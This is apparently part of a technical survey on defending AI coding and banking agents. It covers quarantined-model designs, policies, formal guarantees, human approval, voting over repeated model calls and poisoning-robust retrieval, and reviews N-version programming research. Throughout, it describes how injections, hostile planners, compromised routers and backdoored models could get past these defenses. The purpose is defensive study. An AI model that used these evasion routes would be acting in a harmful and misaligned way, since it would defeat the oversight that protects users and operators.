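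A strict form of the dual model may be the safest design for a coding agent that installs packages and pushes code. The quarantined model reads outside code and documentation and gives the coding model only a formal description of the functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding model then gets no explanations or examples, so it will do worse with unfamiliar packages.

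### What a hostile quarantined call gains

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses machine-checked definitions, an injection into a dual-model agent cannot add calls to the plan, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. How much protection this gives depends on the plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted the 144 task-attack pairs in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97, the attack needs an action that the plan for the user's task would not contain, so the dual-model separation generally defeats it without any policy. In the other 47, the plan may already contain the action the attacker needs, such as a payment, so a policy is needed to stop the attacker from supplying a false account number.

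A false answer can also send the program down the wrong branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and studies it in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake button can lead the model that reads the screen to report something false, and the program then takes a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another situation. Roughly half the steps in such plans are fallbacks that do not run on a given occasion, so the attacker has many branches to choose from. The defense in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) gives each branch its own list of permitted requests, which limits the harm if the program takes the wrong one.

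A badly written plan can remove the protection. One banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies switched off, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents treated the text as data, but the second included a summary of it in its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by passing such data through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. Attacks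 on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and 0% with the extra channel. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defense, so these results are weak evidence of what a stronger attacker could do to the newest models.

### What a hostile planning call gains

A hostile planning call is far more dangerous, because its reply is the program the agent runs. CaMeL protects this call by keeping untrusted data away from it, but that doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, a router that rewrites the reply, or a user who pastes hostile text into the request. If replies are altered at random at an illustrative rate of 0.001, and each run has one planning call, the share of runs in which an altered reply can choose the actions falls from 3.9% to 0.1%. This reduction doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose which reply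 to alter, because they will choose the planning call's.

If the planner is compromised, only the policy can stop the program it writes, and a policy that checks only where data came from may miss the harm. Suppose the policy forbids payments to any account number that came from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, treats text written directly in the program as trusted. A hostile planner could therefore write the attacker's account number into the program, and the policy would allow the payment. To stop it, the policy has to compare the number with something the planner cannot change, such as a list of approved payees.

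Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, makes this kind of comparison for every action that changes something. Ordinary code refuses the action unless each recipient, amount and object in it appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. The attacks used planted text, but the rule should also work against a hostile planner. Such a planner could send a nasty message to a colleague the user had named, but it could not pay a stranger. Task completion under attack again fell sharply, from 50% without a defense to 29% with CapLite.

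A hostile planner could also exploit gaps in the labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a line that changes it runs. If a secret bank balance causes the program to skip that line, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though the unchanged value reveals something about the balance. They also point out that CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels. An attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time by running a program repeatedly and observing whether the policy blocks it.

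### Policies and proofs

If a model writes the policy, a bad call at that step can remove the limit. Xu and colleagues tested three defenses in which the agent's own model writes the permissions, the graph of allowed tool calls or the checklist that code then enforces. Attacks got through on 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models, respectively. Using a larger model did not solve this. With model-written permissions, attack success rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest. The policy for a dangerous tool should therefore come from a person or from fixed rules. Even then, as *SPA* (2026) notes, CaMeL's guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

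Formal methods can establish that the enforcement works as designed. Garby and colleagues built an agent language and used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that it has a property called noninterference. This means that changing data an observer isn't allowed to learn about does not change the probabilities of what the observer sees. The property does not cover whether the program finishes. The theorem applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model. Even a fully compromised planner cannot get past the checks in the tools, provided its program contains no "endorse" instruction, which marks untrusted data as trusted. But the planner can write that instruction. Values without a label also count as trusted here too, so the typed-in account number would remain a problem.

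CaMeLoT checks the planner's program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker (software that examines every possible path) to test rules such as **A**[¬push **U** approval], which means that no path may push before an approval. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives it as a counterexample and tries again. A hostile planner would face the same check, but the rule covers only the order of the steps, not the contents of the push.

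Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, treat the model as the adversary. The agent has to express each action in formal logic, and a solver refuses any action that would violate fixed rules. In a money-transfer scenario, no attack succeeded, including those that split a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps. The guardrail blocked no legitimate transfer, and the core check took 0.44 milliseconds. The guarantee assumes that every action passes through the guardrail and that the attacker cannot alter the rules or the solver. The rules must also be expressible in logic, which is easy for a cap on total payments, but nobody has a formula for whether a code change is harmless.

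### Tasks that become impossible

Some tasks require an action that a strict policy forbids. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to take the account number from the file. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reading a file lowers the trust level of everything that follows, which blocks most of AgentDojo's banking tasks. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on two models, with its policies off and on. Without attacks, the models completed 67% and 71% of banking tasks with the policies off, and 37.5% with them on.

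Their own agent, with endorsement allowed, completed between 65% and 75% of tasks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A label recording that the account number came from the file cannot show whether the bill is genuine.

The example agent would have the same problem if all source code counted as untrusted, because any fix based on that code would be untrusted too, and a strict policy would refuse every push. The fault assumption in the previous section avoids this by treating the project's files as sound. The coding calls can then read the project directly, and only web pages and package descriptions have to go through a quarantined call.

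### Staged actions and human approval

An action that the orchestrator can undo needs less protection, so it helps to make permanent actions reversible. The agent can save an email as a draft, schedule a payment for the next day, or push code to a separate branch. In each case the permanent step comes later and can have its own check. *APPA* (2026) mentions sandboxes that save the state of running processes. Restoring that state doesn't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so the sandbox also has to block actions that reach outside it.

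Human approval suits the few steps that remain. Willison warned in 2023 that people who have to approve everything soon learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. A person might still review one or two requests per run carefully, but would probably rush through forty. The person also has to be able to recognize the danger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked coding agent that adds a line of code that needs a hostile package. The agent never asks to install the package, but waits for the developer to install it when the program fails to run.

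Ordinary code, rather than a model call, should prepare what the approver reads, because a bad reply from the model can describe a harmful change as harmless. For a push, the approver needs the exact list of changed lines, with any new package shown separately.

### The 40 calls after these limits

Without tool limits, any of the example agent's 40 model calls could request an installation or a push. The limits restrict these requests to calls 18 and 39. For call 18, the orchestrator accepts only packages from an approved list and installs them in a disposable sandbox with no passwords and no network access beyond the package registry. A poor choice of package can then do lasting harm only if the finished program depends on the package and someone merges the program.

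Call 39 is unnecessary, and removing it eliminates the risk of a hostile reply at this step. Once the tests pass, the orchestrator can push the private copy to a separate branch without calling a model, and a person on another computer decides whether to merge it into the main branch.

Writing notes and fetching pages can also cause lasting harm in less obvious ways. Any call that can write to the notes file can influence later runs, so the orchestrator should discard new notes unless a person accepts them. Any call that can fetch a page can leak the contents of its prompt, so the orchestrator should fill in every address itself and use only approved ones.

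With all these limits in place, no single reply can do lasting damage through a tool without a person's approval. But any of the calls that write the code, perhaps a dozen of the 40, could still add a subtle flaw that passes the tests, and the reviewer might merge it. Calls that only read can contribute to such a flaw by misinforming the coding calls about what a function does.

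## Repeating a call and taking a vote

If a call remains dangerous despite tool limits, the orchestrator can run it several times and take a vote on the results. If the errors are independent, a few repetitions make a wrong result very rare. Voting helps less, or not at all, when the model usually gets the question wrong or when an attacker can alter several replies.

### Two out of three

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Suppose also that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. Three replicas then give a right majority with probability

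*P* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

At *p* = 0.99, the vote is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single reply. If each of the example agent's 40 calls had a 1 in 100 error rate, all 40 steps would be right in 67% of runs without voting and 98.8% of runs with it. The orchestrator can make two calls per step and a third only if they disagree, which averages 81 calls per run instead of 120.

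Voting makes things worse if the model is wrong more often than right. At *p* = 0.4, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

### Leading by *k* votes

A more efficient voter keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. With two candidate answers, we can find the success probability by pairing up the possible votes. Take any sequence of replies in which the right answer wins, with *n* wrong replies and *n* + *k* right ones. Its probability is *p*ⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we swap right and wrong throughout, the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times the second, whatever *n* is, so the same ratio holds for the totals. The right answer therefore wins with probability

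*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

When *P* is close to 1, the vote takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls on average. At *p* = 0.99, requiring a lead of two votes gives a wrong answer about once in 10,000 steps, a third as often as taking two out of three. It needs an average of 2.04 calls instead of 2.02. Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer. The table applies the formula to a task of a million steps in which a single wrong step ruins the result.

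| Required lead *k* | One step goes wrong | All million steps are right | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically never | 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically never | 2.04 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 million |

The vote lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total number of model calls grows as *s* ln *s*. At *p* = 0.99, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

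### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier experiments had asked a model for the whole list of moves at once, and success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

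Meyerson and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, for one move per call. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history. The reply had to give the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. The researchers first estimated the model's error rate on a sample of moves, then calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

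The run had no errors. Most moves needed only the first three votes, and the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. More expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if they had never made a mistake, because the run needs at least one call per move.

The small steps matter as much as the voting. If each call produces *m* moves, two replies agree only if all *m* moves match. For a fixed *k*, the cost is 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹ times that of using one move per call. At *p* = 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

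### Discarding suspect replies

The voter also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or did not follow the required format exactly. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. A long reply usually meant the model had become confused. In one example, it misread the position early on and then reasoned in circles until it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Roughly one in a thousand replies of up to about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer replies.

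Discarding long replies helped mainly because their errors tended to fall on the same moves. Long replies were too rare to change the overall error rate much. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. With a high length limit and a parser that repaired badly formatted replies, both were wrong far more often. The strict parser reduced the number of such moves.

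An earlier check had missed this. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times. With an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could rule out that the model always failed on the same moves, but not that a few moves were unusually hard. Measuring rare shared errors requires a much larger sample.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues print a sample reply for each of the two wrong answers that competed with the right one. Both replies misread the list of disks on the third peg, took the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. They differed only in where they wrote disk 13 in the new list, but the voter compared that position as well as the move, so it counted them as different answers. A voter that compared only the moves would have combined their votes, and the right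 answer would have taken longer to win or might have lost.

### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

The puzzle suited this method unusually well because the steps were known in advance, each had exactly one right reply, and ordinary code could compare the replies character by character. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is more likely than the wrong ones at every step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to study whether a model can carry out a known plan. The example agent has no such plan when it starts, and two good fixes for the same bug may be written quite differently.

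The requirement that the right answer be the most likely one at every step can fail even in a simple puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same three-vote lead to Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at *n* = 14, none at *n* = 15 and 96% at *n* = 16. At *n* = 15, the model was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, but almost never on most of the others. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on a move, and always in the same way, voting until one answer leads by three picks the wrong one 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises this to 98%.

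*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports the same effect in small models answering hard science questions. On most of these problems, a majority vote over many replies was less accurate than a single reply. In the paper's tests, neither the agreement among a few replies nor the model's uncertainty about each word showed which questions voting would hurt. A strong majority is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, at least for questions near the limit of a model's ability. Shared errors are the main threat to voting, and they also occur in separately written programs.

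### An attacker in the vote

An attacker who controls the first *k* replies decides the vote. With *k* = 3, if the first three replies to call 18 all name the same hostile package, the vote ends before a genuine reply arrives. Raising *k* to 6 makes chance errors about a million times rarer at *p* = 0.99, but the attacker only has to alter six replies instead of three, which is no harder for a router that carries all the calls.

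A larger lead helps more if the attacker can't choose which replies to alter. Suppose the orchestrator sends each call through one of five routers at random, and one of them replaces every answer with its own. If all other replies are right, a lead of three votes gives the wrong answer on 1.5% of steps, so 46% of 40-step runs fail. With a lead of six, 99% of runs are correct, but each step takes ten calls, or 400 per run.

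Requiring a larger lead before accepting an answer doesn't make the vote reliable once the altered answer is as common as the right one. If the model is right 99% of the time, the attacker has to alter almost half the replies to reach that point. On harder questions, the attacker can alter fewer. If the model is right 60% of the time and its errors are scattered over many different answers, altering 37.5% of replies is enough.

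An attacker can also disrupt the count without winning votes. Altering every second reply can keep two answers level, so the vote never ends and the bill keeps growing. If the voter discards badly formatted replies, a router can slightly damage each genuine reply so that only its own are counted. The voter therefore needs per-step limits on calls and discards, and it should fail closed when it reaches either.

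Increasing *k* does not protect against a backdoored model either, because the extra calls only produce more copies of the attacker's answer. Using different models helps only if the attacker cannot influence most of them.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that changing how the votes are counted cannot solve this. The proof covers any rule that uses only the final answers and treats all replicas and all answers alike. If such a rule usually picks the right answer when a minority of replicas are corrupted, it picks the right answer less than half the time when a bare majority are. With five replicas, a three-to-two split gives the rule the same input whether the three are honest or corrupted.

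In the paper's experiments, some of the five replicas were corrupted with a private hint favouring one wrong answer. With Llama-3.3-70B on algebra problems, majority voting was right 85% of the time with one corrupted replica, 78% with two and 11% with three. Qwen3-30B often ignored the hint, and its accuracy was still 77% with three corrupted replicas. These hints were mild, and a router that rewrites replies could corrupt them whether or not the model obeys a hint.

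The paper's remedy is to have the replicas take turns writing one shared answer, about 100 tokens at a time, so that an honest replica can correct the reasoning before it reaches a conclusion. A vote then decides among five such answers. When three or four replicas were corrupted, this raised accuracy by an average of 25 points over ordinary voting. But the replicas no longer work separately, and with two of five corrupted, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on the algebra problems was 64%, compared with 81% under ordinary voting.

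### Deciding whether two replies agree

Voting requires determining which replies give the same answer. For short answers, code can extract the final answer from each reply and count the matches. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes two alternatives. A trained model can score the replies, or the language model itself can pick the most coherent one. A bad reply can contain text written to influence the model that chooses, such as an instruction to prefer that reply.

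Exact matching has the opposite problem with free text, because good replies vary in their wording. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tested a company assistant that answers questions from stored notes, one of which contained a false policy. The replicas that read the false note tended to repeat its claim in the same words, while the others said in various ways that they did not know. Two matching bad replies can beat three good ones in such a vote. In a test of 15 questions with five replies each, exact matching chose the false policy for 14 questions. A vote based on a judge model's verdicts on the same replies chose the false policy for only two, but its rate of choosing the false policy rose to 38% when Sharma repeated the test 30 times.

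Sharma's judge labels each reply correct, malicious or neither. A judge in a real agent would often lack information about which policy was genuine, and would have to group replies by meaning instead.

Tool calls are easier to compare because they have a fixed structure. The orchestrator can ignore harmless differences, such as spacing or the order of named arguments, and require everything else to match exactly. A looser rule can count different actions as the same. For example, if the voter accepts names that differ by a letter or two, it counts the misspelled "reqeusts" as a vote for "requests".

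The voter also has to choose which of the matching replies to execute, and these may differ in fields it did not compare. Suppose all three replicas request the same package, but one also tells the installer to download it from an attacker's server. A voter that compares only package names would treat all three as matching, and if it runs the first to arrive, it may run the hostile one. Sharma's algorithm has the same weakness, since it returns the first reply that received the winning verdict, including anything in that reply that the judge did not consider. It is safer to build a new tool call from only the fields the voter compared.

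Candidate programs rarely match character by character, so a voter has to compare what they do. It can run each candidate on the same inputs, group those that produce the same outputs, and pick one from the largest group. Programs that agree on those inputs may still differ on others. For example, a hostile replica can write a billing program that is correct for every customer number but one, and it will join the largest group unless the tests include that number. The orchestrator should therefore choose the test inputs after it has received the programs, and keep those inputs out of every prompt.

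### Giving each replica different documents

If several documents can each answer the question, the orchestrator can give each replica a different one, so that a poisoned document affects only one vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which applies this idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents related to a question and a model answers from them.

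For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG makes one call per document and takes the most common answer. Suppose a search returns ten pages and an attacker can add one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked. If the nine remaining good pages give five votes for A, two for B and two for "don't know", the attacker can raise B to three at most, and A still wins. In general, if the winner leads by more than *k′* votes among the remaining good documents, *k′* planted documents cannot change the result, whatever they contain and even if the attacker knows the whole system. If the attacker can instead rewrite any *k′* of the original documents, each rewrite can move a vote from A to B, so A's lead in the original vote must exceed 2*k′*.

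Free-text replies need a different way of counting votes. RobustRAG's keyword method counts how many replies contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. A final call then answers the question using the remaining keywords but not the documents. A second method works one token at a time, adding up the probabilities that the separate calls give to each possible next token. One poisoned document can change a token's total by at most 1.

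With ten documents, one of them poisoned, the guarantee lowers accuracy only slightly on multiple-choice questions. Llama-2-7B answered 79% correctly without the defense and 78% with it, and for 69% of questions no poisoned document could have made the answer wrong. Short written answers were harder to guarantee. With the keyword method, Mistral-7B answered 71% of questions correctly, slightly more than without the defense, but its answers were guaranteed for only 38%. The attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried succeeded on at most 15% of questions. The guarantee disappears when half the documents are poisoned.

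Accuracy falls more for long text, because a list of keywords loses much of what the replies contained. On short biographies, the keyword method lowered Mistral-7B's quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100. Putting several documents in each group improves the replicas' answers but leaves fewer votes, which weakens the guarantee. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary retrieval.

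*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduced this loss. The system also answers from each document separately, but then uses a small language model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaks ties in favor of documents the search engine ranked higher, and gives the whole set to a final call. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, where the attack is a planted instruction in one of them. The question columns give the percentage answered correctly, and the biography columns give a quality score out of 100.

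| System | Questions, no attack | Questions, first document poisoned | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, last document poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 77 | 49 | 81 | 10 |
| RobustRAG, keyword method | 71 | 68 | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 80 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG produces better text but has a weaker guarantee. Its theorem applies only when there are many documents, at most a fifth of them are poisoned, and the comparison model rarely makes mistakes. With eight good documents, for example, the model must report false contradictions in fewer than one in 16 pairs. Shen and colleagues used a model that scores about 91% on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. If the model misses a contradiction, a poisoned document can reach the final call, where it can influence the whole answer instead of adding one vote.

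Later systems avoid making a separate call for every document. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for a cluster containing more than half of all possible small groups of documents. With ten documents grouped in pairs, this method tolerates two poisoned documents, because 28 of the 45 pairs are still clean. It does not tolerate three, which leave only 21 clean pairs. In one test with 20% of the documents poisoned, the system answered correctly 71% of the time and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The method guarantees a limit on how far the combined numbers can move, but not that the answer stays correct. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents whose numbers look unusual. It assumes that most documents are clean and that the attacker has no access to the model that produces the numbers.

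For the example agent, this approach suits call 18. Ten web pages by different people may each recommend a parser, and if ten replicas vote and can choose only from the approved list, the simple multiple-choice guarantee applies. The pages have to be independent, because one attacker can publish several. The guarantee covers only attacks through the documents, so a hostile router or a backdoored model can still alter all ten votes. The approach does not suit the calls that fix the bug, because the project has only one copy of the billing code and every replica has to read it.

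The notes file falls between these cases, because an attacker can keep adding notes until every fixed group contains one. Sharma therefore gives each replica a random selection of notes. With 20 relevant notes, one of them false, and five replicas that each read five notes, a replica has a 25% chance of reading the false one. At least three of the five replicas read it 10.4% of the time, so the attack can succeed no more often than that if the judge makes no mistakes. It succeeded in 8% of 450 trials. The share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%, because some replicas missed the note they needed. The limit on the attack's success rises to 40% with two false notes and 68% with three, so the method is useful only if something else restricts how many notes an attacker can add.

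## Why separately written versions fail together

Running several copies of a program does not protect against a mistake in the program, because every copy repeats it. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. According to Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, the active unit shut down after a numeric overflow, a result too large for the space meant to hold it. The backup had just shut down for the same reason, so it could not take over, and the launch failed.

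N-version programming runs separately written programs instead of copies of one program. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed it in the late 1970s. Teams write the versions from the same specification without talking to one another, and the programs vote on each input. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

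### The independence assumption

Supporters' hopes for the method depended on the versions failing independently, as in the earlier calculation for repeated calls. Some expected voting to replace part of the usual testing. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), cite a suggestion that developers could buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

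Engineers were already using pairs of programs in safety-critical systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red. These pairs could detect a fault but not work around it, which was acceptable because both systems had a safe way to stop.

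Airbus also used separately written programs on the A320, A330 and A340. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch faulty requirements, which a vote cannot catch if every version follows them.

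### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently, which earlier studies had not done. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs from one specification, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. It had to check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. For each input it produced 241 yes-or-no results, and any wrong result counted as a failure.

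The students received 15 worked examples and could choose their own methods, but had to write in Pascal. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers drew a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

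The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%.

To predict how often versions should fail together, Knight and Leveson started from the failure rate *pᵢ* of each version. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on an input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇).

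The probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of 27 terms, one for each version failing while the others succeed. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, which comes to about 127 inputs in a million with the measured failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

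Programs from different universities failed together, so shared classes do not explain the joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding made it wrong in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers handled only one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on every input where the second did. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

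*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that voting still helped. Averaged over every possible group of three versions, a two-out-of-three vote failed 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Part of the 19-fold gain came from outvoting the one very poor program, and without that program the gain was 11-fold. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions, so the average gain isn't guaranteed for any particular group.

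### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment in papers and talks. About five years after the first publication, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics' main evidence was an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with six programs in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, and faults that look unrelated in the code can still make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included Kelly tested for independence with 20 versions and also rejected it.

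The critics also blamed a casual programming process and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the average failure rate was 0.0007, far below the rates reported for earlier UCLA experiments. They conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. A person writing tests may well overlook the same cases as the programmers.

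Critics also complained that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left programs less room to differ than UCLA's 64-page one. The opposite seems true, because Knight and Leveson kept theirs short by leaving out how to solve the problem, whereas UCLA's prescribed algorithms and intermediate results.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure matters more for agents. He argued that a majority of versions can fail without the system giving a wrong answer, provided their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is reasonable for flight control, but if the example agent gets two different wrong package names, it can refuse to install either, which only causes a delay. The objection has little effect on this experiment's figures, however, because the outputs are yes-or-no, so two versions that are both wrong on the same output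 must agree. A recount that voted on each output separately gave identical results.

The experiment therefore supports Knight and Leveson's narrow conclusion that the versions did not fail independently on this problem. A stricter process might reduce joint failures, but they knew of no controlled experiment that had shown this.

### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if their authors work in perfect isolation. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. This is the input's difficulty. For a fixed input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

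*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The second step follows from the definition of variance. The term (E[*θ*])² is the independent prediction, so the excess is exactly the variance of the difficulty. It disappears only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 0.005. The table gives the probability of each kind of failure.

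| Inputs | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (1%) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Easy (99%) | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| All | 0.00995 | 0.00252 | 0.00507 |
| All, if failures were independent | 0.00995 | 0.000099 | 0.000295 |

Two versions fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the input was hard about half the time, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 1% to 25%.

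The vote only halves the failure rate, because three versions do no better than one on the hard inputs. Adding more versions removes the remaining errors on easy inputs, but the overall rate cannot fall below 0.5%. If the failure probability on hard inputs were 0.6, one version would fail on 1.1% of inputs and a vote of three on 0.66%, but adding more versions would raise the rate back towards 1%. The same effect occurred with repeated calls to one model, GPT-5.2, on puzzle moves it usually got wrong.

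Eckhardt and Lee's own example uses a milder spread of difficulty, which they assumed because they had no measurements. Single versions fail on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and the target is less than 1 failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with the assumed spread it takes 17.

Testers therefore cannot calculate a group's failure rate from the failure rates of single versions alone, and have to test the group itself. To be 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 inputs, a tester needs about 4,600 representative inputs in a row without a failure. For at most 1 in a million, the tester needs about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems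 need.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

An input that is hard for one programming method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions whose developers have to use different methods, such as different languages or test procedures. If methods A and B have difficulties *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ, then

*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*ₐ]E[*θ*ᵦ] + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ).

The covariance, Cov, measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. In the numerical example, suppose method B has its own hard 1% of inputs, all easy for method A. Both versions then fail together with probability 0.0000745, slightly less than if they failed independently and about 34 times less than when they share the hard inputs.

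Real methods may not differ this much. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that experiment as rather contrived. Even with a positive correlation, two versions written using different but equally reliable methods should on average do better than two written using the same method. But a much less reliable second method can cancel the benefit.

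Two-out-of-three voting does not give the same assurance, because the vote can fail more often than any of the methods it combines. Suppose each pair of methods fails on a separate 1% of inputs. Each method then fails on 2% of inputs, but the vote fails on 3%. Any two of the methods fail together on only 1%, so when it is acceptable for the agent to stop, it may be safer to use two versions from different methods and refuse the action if they disagree.

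### One good version or several ordinary ones

Versions whose failures are correlated may still be worth the money. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions with a voter are more reliable than one version built with the best available methods, and cheaper in the long run where failures are expensive. If voting reduces failures 19-fold and the best methods reduce a single version's failures by less than that, voting is more reliable.

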